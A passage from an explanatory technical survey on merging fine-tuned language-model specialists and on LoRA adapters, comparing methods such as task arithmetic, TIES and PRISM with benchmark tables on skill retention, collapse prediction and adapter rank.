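The advantage was much smaller in the same paper's merge of five Llama-3.1-8B specialists, where retention was 98.4% with task singular vectors, 97.1% with task arithmetic and 96.0% with TIES. On the mathematics and coding pair from Lee and colleagues, Iso-C scored 29.3 at its default coefficient, no better than DARE. Its score rose to 66.6 when they cut the coefficient to a fifth of the default, which again suggests that the size of the merged update matters.

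### Some tasks suffer under every method

Cao and colleagues found that the choice of merging method affected accuracy much less than the task did, which suggests that the methods don't address the real cause of the damage. When they merged eight specialists from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba's open Qwen family, plain averaging lowered accuracy on a movie-review test only from 97.1% to 95.1%. On WNLI, a yes-or-no test of what a pronoun refers to, it lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 12.7%, and the other four methods left it between 11% and 20%. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so the merged models must have been systematically wrong or have answered in a form that the scoring rejected.

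A statistical test on all these merges found that the task had a very strong effect on the loss (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶) and the method had no significant effect (p = 0.575). Since every merge included all eight specialists, the test shows that some tasks are fragile but can't show whether particular combinations are incompatible. Cao and colleagues partly tested combinations in another group of eight by replacing the task that suffered most with tasks that looked more compatible. The worst loss fell from 71% to 18% or 19%, but removing the worst case was likely to bring some improvement anyway.

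They also merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists to find what predicts the loss. The loss correlated significantly with the distance between the two specialists' *hidden states* (the numbers inside each network as it processes the same text) under every method except DARE. Part of their explanation is geometric. If two specialists' hidden states for some input lie a distance Δ apart, a merged model's hidden state must be at least Δ/2 from one of them. The share of weights with opposite signs did not correlate significantly with the loss under any method.

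Cao and colleagues also prove that some average comes close to this limit, but their proof assumes that every mixture of the specialists keeps the training loss low. As discussed under linear mode connectivity, there is no reason to expect this of specialists for different tasks, and a merge that collapses violates this assumption.

They conclude that conflicts between weights predict collapse poorly. But all four of their weight measures are ratios or angles, which stay the same if both task vectors double in length, so they could not have detected an effect of the vectors' length.

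### Predicting which merges collapse

Lee and colleagues built a score that does include size. Suppose that, at each weight, every specialist's change consists of a shared useful part plus independent noise with variance *v*. Averaging *K* specialists reduces the variance of the noise to v/K, and multiplying the average by a coefficient *c* gives noise with a standard deviation of c√(v/K). They replace the unknown *v* with the average interference across the merged weights:

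score = c √(average interference / K)

The score needs only the models' weights and takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a 7-billion-weight model.

Their default merge is cautious. They shrink longer task vectors to the length of the shortest, average them, and multiply the average by c = 1/K. With two specialists, each shrunken task vector is therefore added at a quarter of its strength, or λ = 0.25 in the notation of task arithmetic. They also merge only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and keep the base model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

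They evaluated 22 merges of two to eight specialists from four model families. A merge counted as destructive if its average on six tests fell more than 10 points below the base model's, or if its perplexity exceeded 100. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about ordinary text. A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens, while the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base scores 8.6. Seven merges were destructive, and the other fifteen were harmless, scoring no more than a point below the base. The table shows all seven destructive merges and three of the harmless ones. The "PRISM" column gives the result of a repair method described below.

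| Merge | Score (× 10⁻³) | Cancellation ratio | Base | Plain averaging | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Destructive* | | | | | |
| Japanese + biomedical, 1.5B | 5.19 | 0.34 | 56.1 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| Math + Coder, 1.5B | 4.94 | 0.25 | 56.3 | 37.1 | 55.8 |
| Math + Coder, 7B | 4.25 | 0.29 | 68.0 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| R1-Distill (reasoning) + Coder, 7B | 4.24 | 0.29 | 68.1 | 49.7 | 67.7 |
| Math-PRM (grades solutions) + Coder, 7B | 4.17 | 0.29 | 68.1 | 53.7 | 67.6 |
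| Math + Finance, 7B | 0.65 | 0.04 | 68.1 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Coder + Coder-Instruct, 7B | 0.19 | 0.01 | 68.1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| *Harmless* | | | | | |
| DeepSeek mathematics + chat, 7B | 0.23 | 0.35 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama R1-Distill + Tulu-3 (assistant), 8B | 0.09 | 0.35 | 59.3 | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| Eight specialists with the same light training, 7B | 0.003 | 0.72 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 68.0 |

After measuring nine merges, Lee and colleagues set a threshold of 1.9 × 10⁻³. They then used it to predict the outcomes of fourteen merges before evaluating them, and got twelve right. The two they got wrong were Math with Finance and Coder with Coder-Instruct, which they had expected to be harmless but which collapsed. Among the 22 merges, five of the seven destructive ones were above the threshold, and none of the fifteen harmless ones were. (The 22 exclude one of the fourteen predicted merges, an early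 version of the Japanese and biomedical pair.)

Twelve correct predictions out of fourteen is a good result, but predicting "harmless" every time would have got nine right. The destructive merges above the threshold are also much alike. Four of the five combine a Qwen coding model with a Qwen-based mathematics or reasoning model, and Lee and colleagues constructed the fifth themselves.

A low score is less reliable than a high one. Another 28 public pairs without a coding specialist all scored below half the threshold, but so did Math with Finance, which lost 31 points.

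### Sign conflict misleads, and size predicts better

The cancellation ratio would have been a misleading warning of damage. The merge with the highest ratio, 0.72, was harmless, while the destructive merge of Coder with Coder-Instruct had a ratio of 0.01. To compare possible predictors, Lee and colleagues paired every destructive merge with every harmless one and calculated how often the destructive merge had the higher value. Random guessing would score 50%.

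| Statistic | Destructive merge has the higher value |
|---|---|
| Total size of the changes | 100% |
| Size of the average change | 100% |
| Interference score | 98% |
| Cancellation ratio | 25% |
| Disagreement relative to total size | 8% |

Disagreement relative to size is almost the same as the share of opposite signs, and it misleads because it ignores how large the changes are. Two specialists that moved a weight by +0.001 and −0.001 disagree completely but do no harm. Light fine-tuning produces many such tiny, random-looking changes, so harmless merges often show more sign conflict than destructive ones. Choosing the right sign can still improve a merge, as it did when Yadav and colleagues supplied better signs, but counting the conflicts doesn't reveal whether the merge will collapse.

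More surprisingly, the total size of the changes worked better than the interference score, separating the destructive merges from the harmless ones without error in all 22 cases. The smallest total among the destructive merges was 21 times the largest among the harmless ones. This gap implies that disagreement made up less than 2% of the total squared change in the two merges that the interference score missed. Those pairs resemble the +4 and +4 case, in which the specialists made nearly the same large change and the variance is close to zero.

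Those two merges probably collapsed because heavy training had moved the weights so far that only the complete set of changes still worked. Interference between specialists can hardly be the cause. If Coder and Coder-Instruct changed the base in nearly the same way, merging them amounts to applying one specialist at partial strength and only to the feed-forward layers. The interference score does well on the other merges partly because large changes usually also differ from each other by large amounts.

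### Why more training can make a pair unmergeable

If two specialists' changes to a weight grow from +4 and −4 to +8 and −8, the interference rises from 16 to 64 and the score doubles. Each specialist may be better than before, because all its weights adapted to one another during training. Merging breaks up these matched changes, and it causes more disruption when the changes are larger.

Lee and colleagues tested this by training two specialists from Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. During training, the pair's score grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, as distance does in a random walk. After a billion tokens each, the score was 0.70 × 10⁻³ and the merge was harmless, at 55.4 against the base model's 56.1. If the score kept growing this way, it would cross the threshold after about 7.5 billion tokens.

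Instead of training for that long, they raised the learning rate fivefold and trained each specialist on about a billion more tokens. Both improved on their own text, the Japanese one considerably (its perplexity fell from 16.7 to 12.2). The score rose to 5.19 × 10⁻³, and the merged model lost 20.3 points against the base, as they had predicted. The experiment therefore tested further training at a high learning rate, and the figure of 7.5 billion tokens at the original rate is an extrapolation. Ilharco and colleagues had already found that high learning rates hurt merges more than they hurt specialists.

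The best coding model the company can download may therefore also be the hardest to merge. Developers often build strong coding models by continuing to pretrain a base model on very large amounts of code, which moves the weights much further than a short fine-tuning run does.

### Does PRISM keep the skill or protect the base?

PRISM, the repair that Lee and colleagues propose, averages the task vectors first and removes most of the average afterwards. For each layer it computes a threshold

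t = √(average interference in the layer) × √(2 ln n)

where *n* is the number of merged weights in the layer, about 100 million in a 7-billion-weight model. This makes *t* about six times the typical disagreement. PRISM sets every averaged change smaller than *t* to zero and moves the others towards zero by *t*. With t = 5, for example, a change of +8 becomes +3, and a change of +4 disappears. If fewer than 0.1% of the changes in a matrix survive, PRISM lowers the threshold until about 0.1% do.

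The method skips these steps when the cancellation ratio is below 0.1, on the grounds that the disagreement then comes mostly from one specialist's changes alone and may be useful. Because of this rule, the merges of Math with Finance and Coder with Coder-Instruct stayed broken.

On the Math and Coder pair at 7 billion weights, PRISM appears to repair the merged model, raising the six-task mean from 49.5 to 67.8. The table also includes the base model's scores. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, MATH of competition problems, and HumanEval and MBPP of short programming tasks.

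| Model | Six-task mean | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.0 | 38.2 | 83.8 | 56.7 | 63.8 |
| Math specialist | 61.5 | 53.6 | 83.8 | 34.1 | 56.2 |
| Coder specialist | 64.8 | 41.4 | 82.4 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
| Plain averaging | 49.5 | 5.8 | 23.0 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
| TIES | 61.1 | 24.6 | 65.8 | 17.7 | 43.0 |
| PRISM | 67.8 | 30.2 | 82.4 | 51.2 | 62.8 |

PRISM scores higher than the other merges but lower than the base model in every column. The Math specialist had gained 15.4 points over the base on MATH, but the PRISM merge lost that entire gain and fell 8 points below the base. It retains 56% of the specialist's MATH score, while the base already had 71%. The six-task mean doesn't show this loss because the tasks mostly test general knowledge and common sense. Only one involves mathematics and none involves programming, and the base outscores both specialists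 on the mean.

PRISM's update is also very small, only 2.2% as long as the plain average. As a check, Lee and colleagues shrank the whole plain average to that length, without selecting any weights, and the result scored 68.1 on the six tasks. Almost any method that adds so little to the base will avoid a collapse.

The best evidence that PRISM keeps some skill is a second coding evaluation, with different prompts and stricter tests. The PRISM merge beat the base on all four measures, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, while the uniformly shrunken average scored slightly below the base. The largest gain, from 62.8 to 65.9 on HumanEval, is five problems out of 164. The evaluation set-up also affects scores much more than the merge does, since the Math specialist scored 34.1 on HumanEval in one evaluation and 66.5 in the other.

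So PRISM mainly protects the base model. A company whose merge exceeds the threshold could get nearly the same result by not merging. Lee and colleagues recommend plain averaging below the threshold, where PRISM can lose gains. With R1-Distill and Tulu-3, plain averaging improved on the base by 3.3 points and PRISM by only 0.3. A merge counts as "harmless" if it didn't damage the base on these six tests, so a harmless merge may have absorbed very little.

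### Training specialists to interfere less

All these methods take the specialists as they are. *Learning Not To Interfere* instead gives each specialist a short extra training run before the merge. The run trains the specialist to keep its original outputs on inputs from its own task and to match the base model's outputs on inputs from the other tasks. The coding specialist, for instance, learns to respond to translation requests as the base model would. This trains directly for weight disentanglement, the property that each task vector affects only its own task. The method needs example inputs from every task but no correct answers, because the original specialist and the base model supply the targets.

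In an experiment on CLIP, researchers took a specialist that reads house numbers with 97.6% accuracy and added the task vectors of seven other specialists at full strength. Its accuracy fell to 41.0%. When they used the retrained versions of the same seven, it fell only to 94.9%.

The language-model experiments used five specialists built from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and five from that of Gemma-2-9B, with every specialist retrained for 500 steps. The table gives average retention over instruction following, coding, mathematics, safety and multilingual reasoning. AdaMerging uses unlabelled inputs to learn a separate merge coefficient for each layer, by making the merged model more confident in its predictions.

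| Merging method | Llama, original | Llama, retrained | Gemma, original | Gemma, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 97.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 104.2 |
| TIES | 96.0 | 100.8 | 99.3 | 104.2 |
| Task singular vectors | 98.4 | 100.4 | 103.0 | 104.6 |
| AdaMerging | 85.6 | 102.9 | 94.8 | 104.3 |

Retraining helped every method. AdaMerging's jump from 85.6% to 102.9% on Llama overstates the benefit, because AdaMerging was the worst method in the table without retraining. Compared with the best merge of the original specialists, retraining added 4.5 points on Llama and 1.6 on Gemma.

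One test also accounts for much of the retention above 100%. The best Llama merge scored 93.7 on safety, while the safety specialist scored 84.6. That test penalises refusing harmless requests as well as answering harmful ones, so a specialist that refuses too readily is easy to beat. Without the safety test, that merge's average retention is 100.9%. The comparison doesn't include the base models' scores, so we can't calculate how much of the gap between base and specialist the merges closed. The base models were capable assistants to begin with, and part of the high retention may come from skills they already had.

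The retraining used the inputs of the test questions, though not their answers, which could have inflated the results. The researchers repeated the experiment on CLIP with other data. Accuracy was 89.0% with inputs from the training set, 88.0% with inputs from a validation set and 88.7% with test inputs, compared with 85.4% without retraining. At least for images, the gain doesn't depend on using the test inputs.

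A merged model with high retention can still get different questions right than the specialist did. The researchers measured the share of the specialist's correct answers that the merged model also got right. For instruction following on Llama, using AdaMerging, retraining raised this share from 25.7% to 78.7%. Retention on that test was almost 99% after retraining, so the merged model failed about a fifth of the requests that the specialist handled and made up for them by handling others that the specialist got wrong.

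## How much skill survives when real language models are merged?

Researchers measure how much of each specialist's ability a merged model keeps, which is called retention, and whether it scores higher overall than every model that went into it. Suppose a coding specialist scores 80 on programming and 40 on translation, and a translation specialist scores 40 and 80. A merged model that scores 65 on both tests has the highest average of the three, but it scores almost a fifth lower than each specialist in that specialist's own field. A company that wants to stop paying for a separate coding model should care mainly about retention.

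### Retention across eight base models

He and colleagues trained five specialists from each of eight base models, then merged each set of five. The table gives average retention, in percent, for four of the merging methods they compared. Localize-and-Stitch, which had the highest overall average, trains a mask that picks out the weights each skill depends on, and adds only the changes in those weights to the base model. The last column gives the task-arithmetic merge's score, as a percentage of the base model's, on other skills such as general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation from French.

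| Base model | Plain averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | Localize-and-Stitch | Other skills kept (task arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 66.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 76.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B, instruction-tuned | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 | 101.6 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 57.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 94.4 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 89.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 75.2 |
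| Gemma-2 9B, instruction-tuned | 98.3 | 104.6 | 101.1 | 100.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 81.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 91.7 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 95.1 | 91.9 |

Each figure averages five domains, so it can hide a severe loss in one skill.

Retention was higher for the instruction-tuned base models. He and colleagues suggest that specialists built from these models share more training and therefore end up closer together. But part of the difference may only reflect higher starting scores, since an instruction-tuned model can already follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

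Larger models also retained more of the specialists' performance when merged. He and colleagues write that merges of the larger pretrained models consistently recover over 90% of it, but on Llama-3.1 8B only the two versions of Localize-and-Stitch passed 90%. The other seven methods kept between 79% and 85%.

The same larger models lost more of their other skills. Across all the methods, merges of the two large pretrained models kept 60% to 82% of the base model's scores on the other tests, while merges of the two small ones kept 85% to 100%. This may be because the larger models were trained harder. He and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B and 9B models at five times the smaller models' learning rate, and added reinforcement learning for the larger models' mathematics specialists. MergeBench therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

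No method was best at preserving both the specialists' skills and the base model's other skills. On average, TIES kept more of the base model's other skills than task arithmetic did (91.7% against 88.3%) but less of the specialists' skills (84.8% against 87.2%). Training one model on all five domains together generally gave better results in those domains than merging, especially when the tasks didn't conflict and the data were balanced, but it lost more of the base model's other skills. Joint training also takes about as much compute as training the five specialists separately, so merging saves little compute if the specialists don't exist yet.

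If the models to be merged already exist, most of the work is in tuning the merge. For task arithmetic, He and colleagues tested 10 coefficients, and for TIES and DARE they tested 30 combinations of settings each. Localize-and-Stitch needs no such search, but training its masks takes about as much memory as full fine-tuning. He and colleagues recommend starting with plain averaging, which needs no tuning.

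### Merging models of up to 64 billion weights

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Yadav, Vu and colleagues ran 384 merges of PaLM-2, a closed Google model, in four sizes. They trained eight specialists from each pretrained model and eight from its instruction-tuned version, for tasks such as summarisation, sentiment analysis and question answering. The table shows the percentage of skill retained after merging with task arithmetic.

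| Weights | Pretrained, 2 merged | Pretrained, 8 merged | Instruction-tuned, 2 merged | Instruction-tuned, 8 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66 | 39 | 91 | 86 |
| 8 billion | 68 | 42 | 95 | 88 |
| 24 billion | 72 | 46 | 96 | 92 |
| 64 billion | 80 | 67 | 100 | 93 |

Larger models kept more of the specialists' skill after merging, but instruction tuning helped more than size. With eight specialists merged, the smallest instruction-tuned model kept 86% of their performance, while a pretrained model 64 times its size kept 67%. Higher starting scores may again explain part of this gap. Yadav and colleagues kept the specialists' tasks out of the instruction-tuning data, but instruction tuning also improves a model on tasks it hasn't seen.

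Joint training remained ahead. On the instruction-tuned models, it reached 96% to 99% of the specialists' performance across all eight tasks.

Yadav and colleagues also conclude that the choice of merging method stops mattering for large instruction-tuned models, but this conclusion depends on a single model size. At 64 billion weights, all four methods they tried kept 93% of the specialists' skill when merging eight of them. At 24 billion, plain averaging kept 77% and task arithmetic 92%, a wider gap than at either smaller size.

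They found some evidence that merging produces skills beyond those of the base model. On tasks that no specialist had trained for, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, a merge of eight specialists built from the 64-billion-weight instruction-tuned model scored 9% above that model, compared with 5% for joint training. At 24 billion weights, task arithmetic and joint training both gained 18%. On the 64-billion-weight pretrained model, joint training gained 72% and merging gained 35%. He et al. object that the tasks in this study require little reasoning, and that outsiders can't repeat the experiments because the models are closed.

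### Merging inside a commercial model

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a 111-billion-weight model for businesses, describes merging models at two points in training. Cohere first trained a general instruction-following model, then fine-tuned six copies of it to specialize in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual text, answering from retrieved documents, and general work with long texts. It merged the six, trained six new specialists from the merged model by reinforcement learning and related methods, and merged those too. Finally, it trained the result further to improve its style and repair damage from merging.

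According to Cohere, the merged model scored 1.8% lower than the specialists on average. It kept the most skill in general tasks and in answering from retrieved documents, and lost the most in code. In mathematics, it stayed within a few percentage points of the specialist on most tests. This is high retention for such a large model, but Cohere was reporting on its own product. The company in our example also wants coding, the skill that was retained least.

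Cohere merged the six models by taking a weighted average of them, and saw no significant improvement from more complex methods. Giving the coding specialist a larger share of the average usually made the merged model better at code, but Cohere found it hard to predict which other skills would get worse. Its staff adjusted the shares by hand and also tried many small variations automatically.

Akiba and colleagues automated the whole search for a merging recipe with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful recipes. They used it to combine Japanese-language skill with mathematical skill. According to Yadav and colleagues, the algorithm chooses which layers to merge. Any such search requires testing every candidate. Cohere tracked 500 measurements of its model and found that computing a merge took little compute, while testing it was the bottleneck.

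Cohere also ran merges with one specialist left out to find which specialist was harming the others. Small differences in style or formatting between the specialists' training data could cause this harm, so Cohere also trained each specialist on some data from the other domains. It concluded that consistency between the specialists matters more than how good each one is. In mathematics, the candidate specialists that reasoned best sometimes made the merged model worse.

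For Cohere, the main benefit was organisational. Each team could choose its own data and training method, and the company could rebalance the final model's skills without retraining it. Specialists trained on short texts became worse at handling long ones, but averaging a specialist with the model it started from recovered much of that ability while keeping the new skill.

Merging worked less well for special tokens, such as the markers that a model uses to call external tools. Only some specialists had trained on these tokens. Starting every specialist from the same instruction-following model worked much better than taking the tokens' weights only from the specialists that had trained on them. A company that downloads a finished coding model can't choose the model's starting point or add data to its training, so it should expect to retain less skill than Cohere reports.

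### Does the merged model beat every model that went into it?

He and colleagues trained their own specialists partly because public ones vary in quality and don't always merge well. They mention, for example, that merging CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat did serious damage even though both descend from Llama 2. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) deliberately used public models in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They chose four base models, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and 8B, and downloaded twelve fine-tuned versions of each. The twelve for the smaller Llama included the five MergeBench specialists, a home-automation model, a model that evaluates offers from the television show *Shark Tank*, and a model with its refusals removed.

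Hitit and colleagues drew fifteen random sets each of two, four, six, eight and ten models, and merged every set with each method. They also merged all twelve models. They tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks covering science, medicine, common sense and reasoning.

Two of their six methods are new here. *Model Stock* averages the fine-tuned models and then moves the result back towards the base. The share of the average that it keeps is

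t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

where *N* is the number of models and θ is the typical angle between their task vectors. If the task vectors are at right angles, cos θ is zero and the method returns the base model. *Subspace Boosting* starts from another method's merge and strengthens the weaker directions in the combined update.

The table shows the average change from the base model's score, in percentage points.

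| Method | 2 merged | 6 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task singular vectors | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Only a quarter of the downloaded models beat their own base model, and on average they scored 1.11 points below it. Yet every task-arithmetic merge of six or more of these models beat the base. The gains were generally less than a point, and the largest was 1.62 points, from merging ten Llama 8B models.

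The one method that worked for Hitit and colleagues was also the simplest. They call it task arithmetic, but it is plain averaging, because their software divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of models. When they turned this division off, accuracy fell quickly as they raised the coefficient.

Hitit and colleagues report that, on three of the four base models, merging all twelve fine-tuned models produced a model that scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than the best of the twelve. The base models' own scores make this less impressive.

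| Base model | Base | Best fine-tuned model, as reported | Merge of twelve, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.3 | 50.4 | +0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 59.0 | −0.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.3 | 54.5 | +1.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | 58.1 | +1.49 |

The figures for the Qwen models are inconsistent. The reported best version of each scores below its base, yet Hitit and colleagues report that a quarter of the Qwen3 4B versions and a third of the Qwen3 8B versions beat the base. If so, the true best versions scored higher than the table shows, and the merges beat them by less than a point, if at all. The best version of Llama 3.1 8B clearly beat its base, and no merge of four or more models beat that version, so a user of that base who wanted the highest average would have done better to download that one model.

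These scores are also a poor measure of how much skill a merged model absorbs. None of the sixteen benchmarks requires the model to write a program, so a merged model could lose all of a coding specialist's skill and still count as an improvement.

A smaller experiment by Hitit and colleagues comes closer to testing retention. They took three medical and three mathematics models built on each of the two Qwen3 bases. With most merging methods, a merge of all six did about as well on medical questions as a merge of the three medical models, and likewise for mathematics. They conclude that clearly separate specialties interfere very little with each other. However, they compared merges only with other merges. The experiment therefore shows that adding a second specialty does little further harm, but it doesn't show how much skill the single-specialty merges had already lost.

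### Why TIES helps one merge and not another

TIES added almost nothing in this study, but it helped in Lee and colleagues' collapsing merge of a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, where it scored more than 11 points higher than plain averaging, though still below the base model. The most likely explanation is how far each merge had moved from its base. Plain averaging had moved the mathematics and coding merge too far, so discarding most of the changes brought it back towards a working model. The averages of public models were already close to their bases, and there TIES discarded useful changes as well.

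When Hitit and colleagues raised the TIES coefficient from 0.1 to 1.9, accuracy fell steadily, so they used 0.1 in the main experiment, which kept the merged models almost identical to the base model. They ran task singular vectors and Iso-C at 1.0, and the resulting models were often two to six times as far from the base as those made with the other methods. Lee and colleagues had rescued an Iso-C merge by cutting its coefficient to a fifth, so the coefficient of 1.0 may explain part of Iso-C's poor result here.

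Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting also stayed close to the base model, but its merges of two models lost 4.5 points on average, so the direction of a change must matter as well as its size.

The number of specialists has opposite effects on the two questions. Hitit and colleagues found that the public models' task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another. If *k* such vectors all have length *L*, their average has length

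L / √k

so an average of two is 71% as long as a single task vector, and an average of twelve only 29%. Adding models therefore keeps the merge closer to the base. But each specialist's own change shrinks even faster, to 50% of its strength with two models and 8% with twelve. This fits both sets of results. With plain averaging, adding public models raised the overall score, whereas in the study by Yadav and colleagues going from two specialists to eight cut retention from 63% to 26% on the smallest pretrained model. A company that wants one particular skill has little reason to average in ten other models.

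Model size can't explain the difference, because the merge that collapsed had 7 billion weights per model and the harmless averages had 3 to 8 billion. Larger models seem to tolerate merging better, but the amount and kind of training behind each specialist can outweigh size. For example, the merging method proposed in *ResMerge* (2026) consistently beat its competitors when reinforcement learning alone had produced the specialists, but not when supervised fine-tuning had come first. A method's ranking on one kind of specialist is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another, and most published specialists have had at least some supervised fine-tuning.

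## How do LoRA adapters store a skill, and how can several be combined?

Most of the specialists discussed so far were whole models, each with its own value for every weight. A *LoRA adapter* (short for "low-rank adaptation") stores a skill in far fewer numbers. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left each matrix W₀ unchanged and added the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

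W = W₀ + (α / r) B A

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, B is *d* by *r* and A is *r* by *k*. The number *r* is the adapter's *rank*, and α (alpha) is a constant that scales the adapter's effect. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the matrix.

A rank-1 adapter for a 3 by 3 matrix shows how this works. Suppose A is the row (1, 2, 0), B is the column (0.5, 0, −1), and α / r is 1. Their product is the change to the matrix:

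| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Six numbers determine all nine changes, but every row of changes must be a multiple of (1, 2, 0). For the input (1, 1, 0), A gives 1 + 2 = 3, and B turns the 3 into (1.5, 0, −3). The network adds this to the ordinary output of W₀. For the input (2, −1, 0), A gives 0, so the adapter has no effect. A rank-16 adapter has 16 such row-and-column pairs, so it can respond to 16 independent patterns in the layer's input.

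### What LoRA training saves and what it still needs

Training adjusts only A and B and leaves W₀ frozen. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the base model.

The frozen weights still take up memory, because the model needs them to run. But full fine-tuning also needs memory for each weight's gradient and for the two running averages per weight used by Adam, the usual training algorithm. LoRA needs this extra memory only for A and B. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is about the size of the model. A rank-4 adapter for two of the matrices in each attention layer took 35 megabytes.

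Once the developer has added the product to W₀, the model runs as fast as before, and subtracting the product restores the base.

Our company would still have to train the adapter on programming data or on the specialist's answers. If it has the specialist's weights, it can instead compute the closest low-rank approximation to the task vector, but it then has to check whether the approximation preserves the skill.

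### When does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

Hu and colleagues' adapters scored on average 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than full fine-tuning on eight language-understanding tasks. John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab published a much broader comparison, *LoRA Without Regret*, in September 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one data set for instruction following and another for reasoning, with ranks from 1 to 512. They searched for the best learning rate for each rank and for full fine-tuning.

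The loss of high-rank adapters fell along nearly the same curve as that of full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed this curve at first but then learned less from each further example, and this slowdown began earlier at lower ranks.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to limited storage. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and memorising a typical training text takes roughly 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, so a rank-16 adapter has about 48 million and could store about 96 million tokens of text. Learning a skill should take less capacity than memorising the examples. The lab can't yet use these counts to predict exactly when an adapter will fall behind.

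Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, found a similar limit when it trained models to write up clinical notes. Adapters of ranks 1 and 4 began to lag behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above kept up with it.

How well LoRA learns also depends on which layers get adapters. Hu and colleagues put them only on the attention layers, and many later researchers did the same. Thinking Machines Lab found that attention-only adapters learn markedly worse than feed-forward adapters, even with the same number of trained weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers (0.25 billion weights) did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers (0.24 billion). Adding attention adapters to feed-forward adapters brought no further gain.

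The lab's tentative explanation is that early fine-tuning depends mostly on the gradients of the layers with the most weights, which in these models are the feed-forward layers. An adapter that leaves those layers out can't reproduce the changes full fine-tuning makes to them.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a developer who reuses the lower rate will get a poor adapter. LoRA's performance also dropped more than full fine-tuning's when each training step averaged over a large batch of examples, and a higher rank didn't help. This may matter little in practice, since both methods worked best with small batches.

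### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

The lab found that even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. It trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarded correct answers. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave the same result, including on AIME competition problems that weren't in the training data.

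A worked answer provides information with every token, while a reward provides only about one bit for a whole attempt: right or wrong. On MATH, the lab used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so training could supply at most about

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

The rank-1 adapter has 3 million weights, more than nine times that number. The argument applies to the common kind of reinforcement learning that gives one reward at the end of each attempt. Methods that extract more information from each attempt could need more capacity.

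Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these experiments, reports that a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. The comparison tracks reward on training problems over 500 training steps, so it confirms that the adapter learned as fast as full fine-tuning but doesn't measure performance on new problems.

A higher rank may even hurt performance here. *Structure Over Scale*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reports that with moderate batch sizes, performance collapsed beyond a certain rank and did not recover. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse at the ranks it tried, so the threshold presumably depends on the training set-up.

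### How much computation does LoRA save?

For a square matrix with N rows, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token. It uses N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how each weight should change. LoRA skips the last of these for the frozen matrix and does a little extra work for A and B, for a total of

2N² + 6Nr

At low ranks, this is slightly more than two-thirds of the compute needed for full fine-tuning. The saving shrinks as the rank rises, as this calculation for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix shows.

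| Rank | Weights in the adapter | Share of the matrix | Computation compared with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% | 67% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% | 67% |
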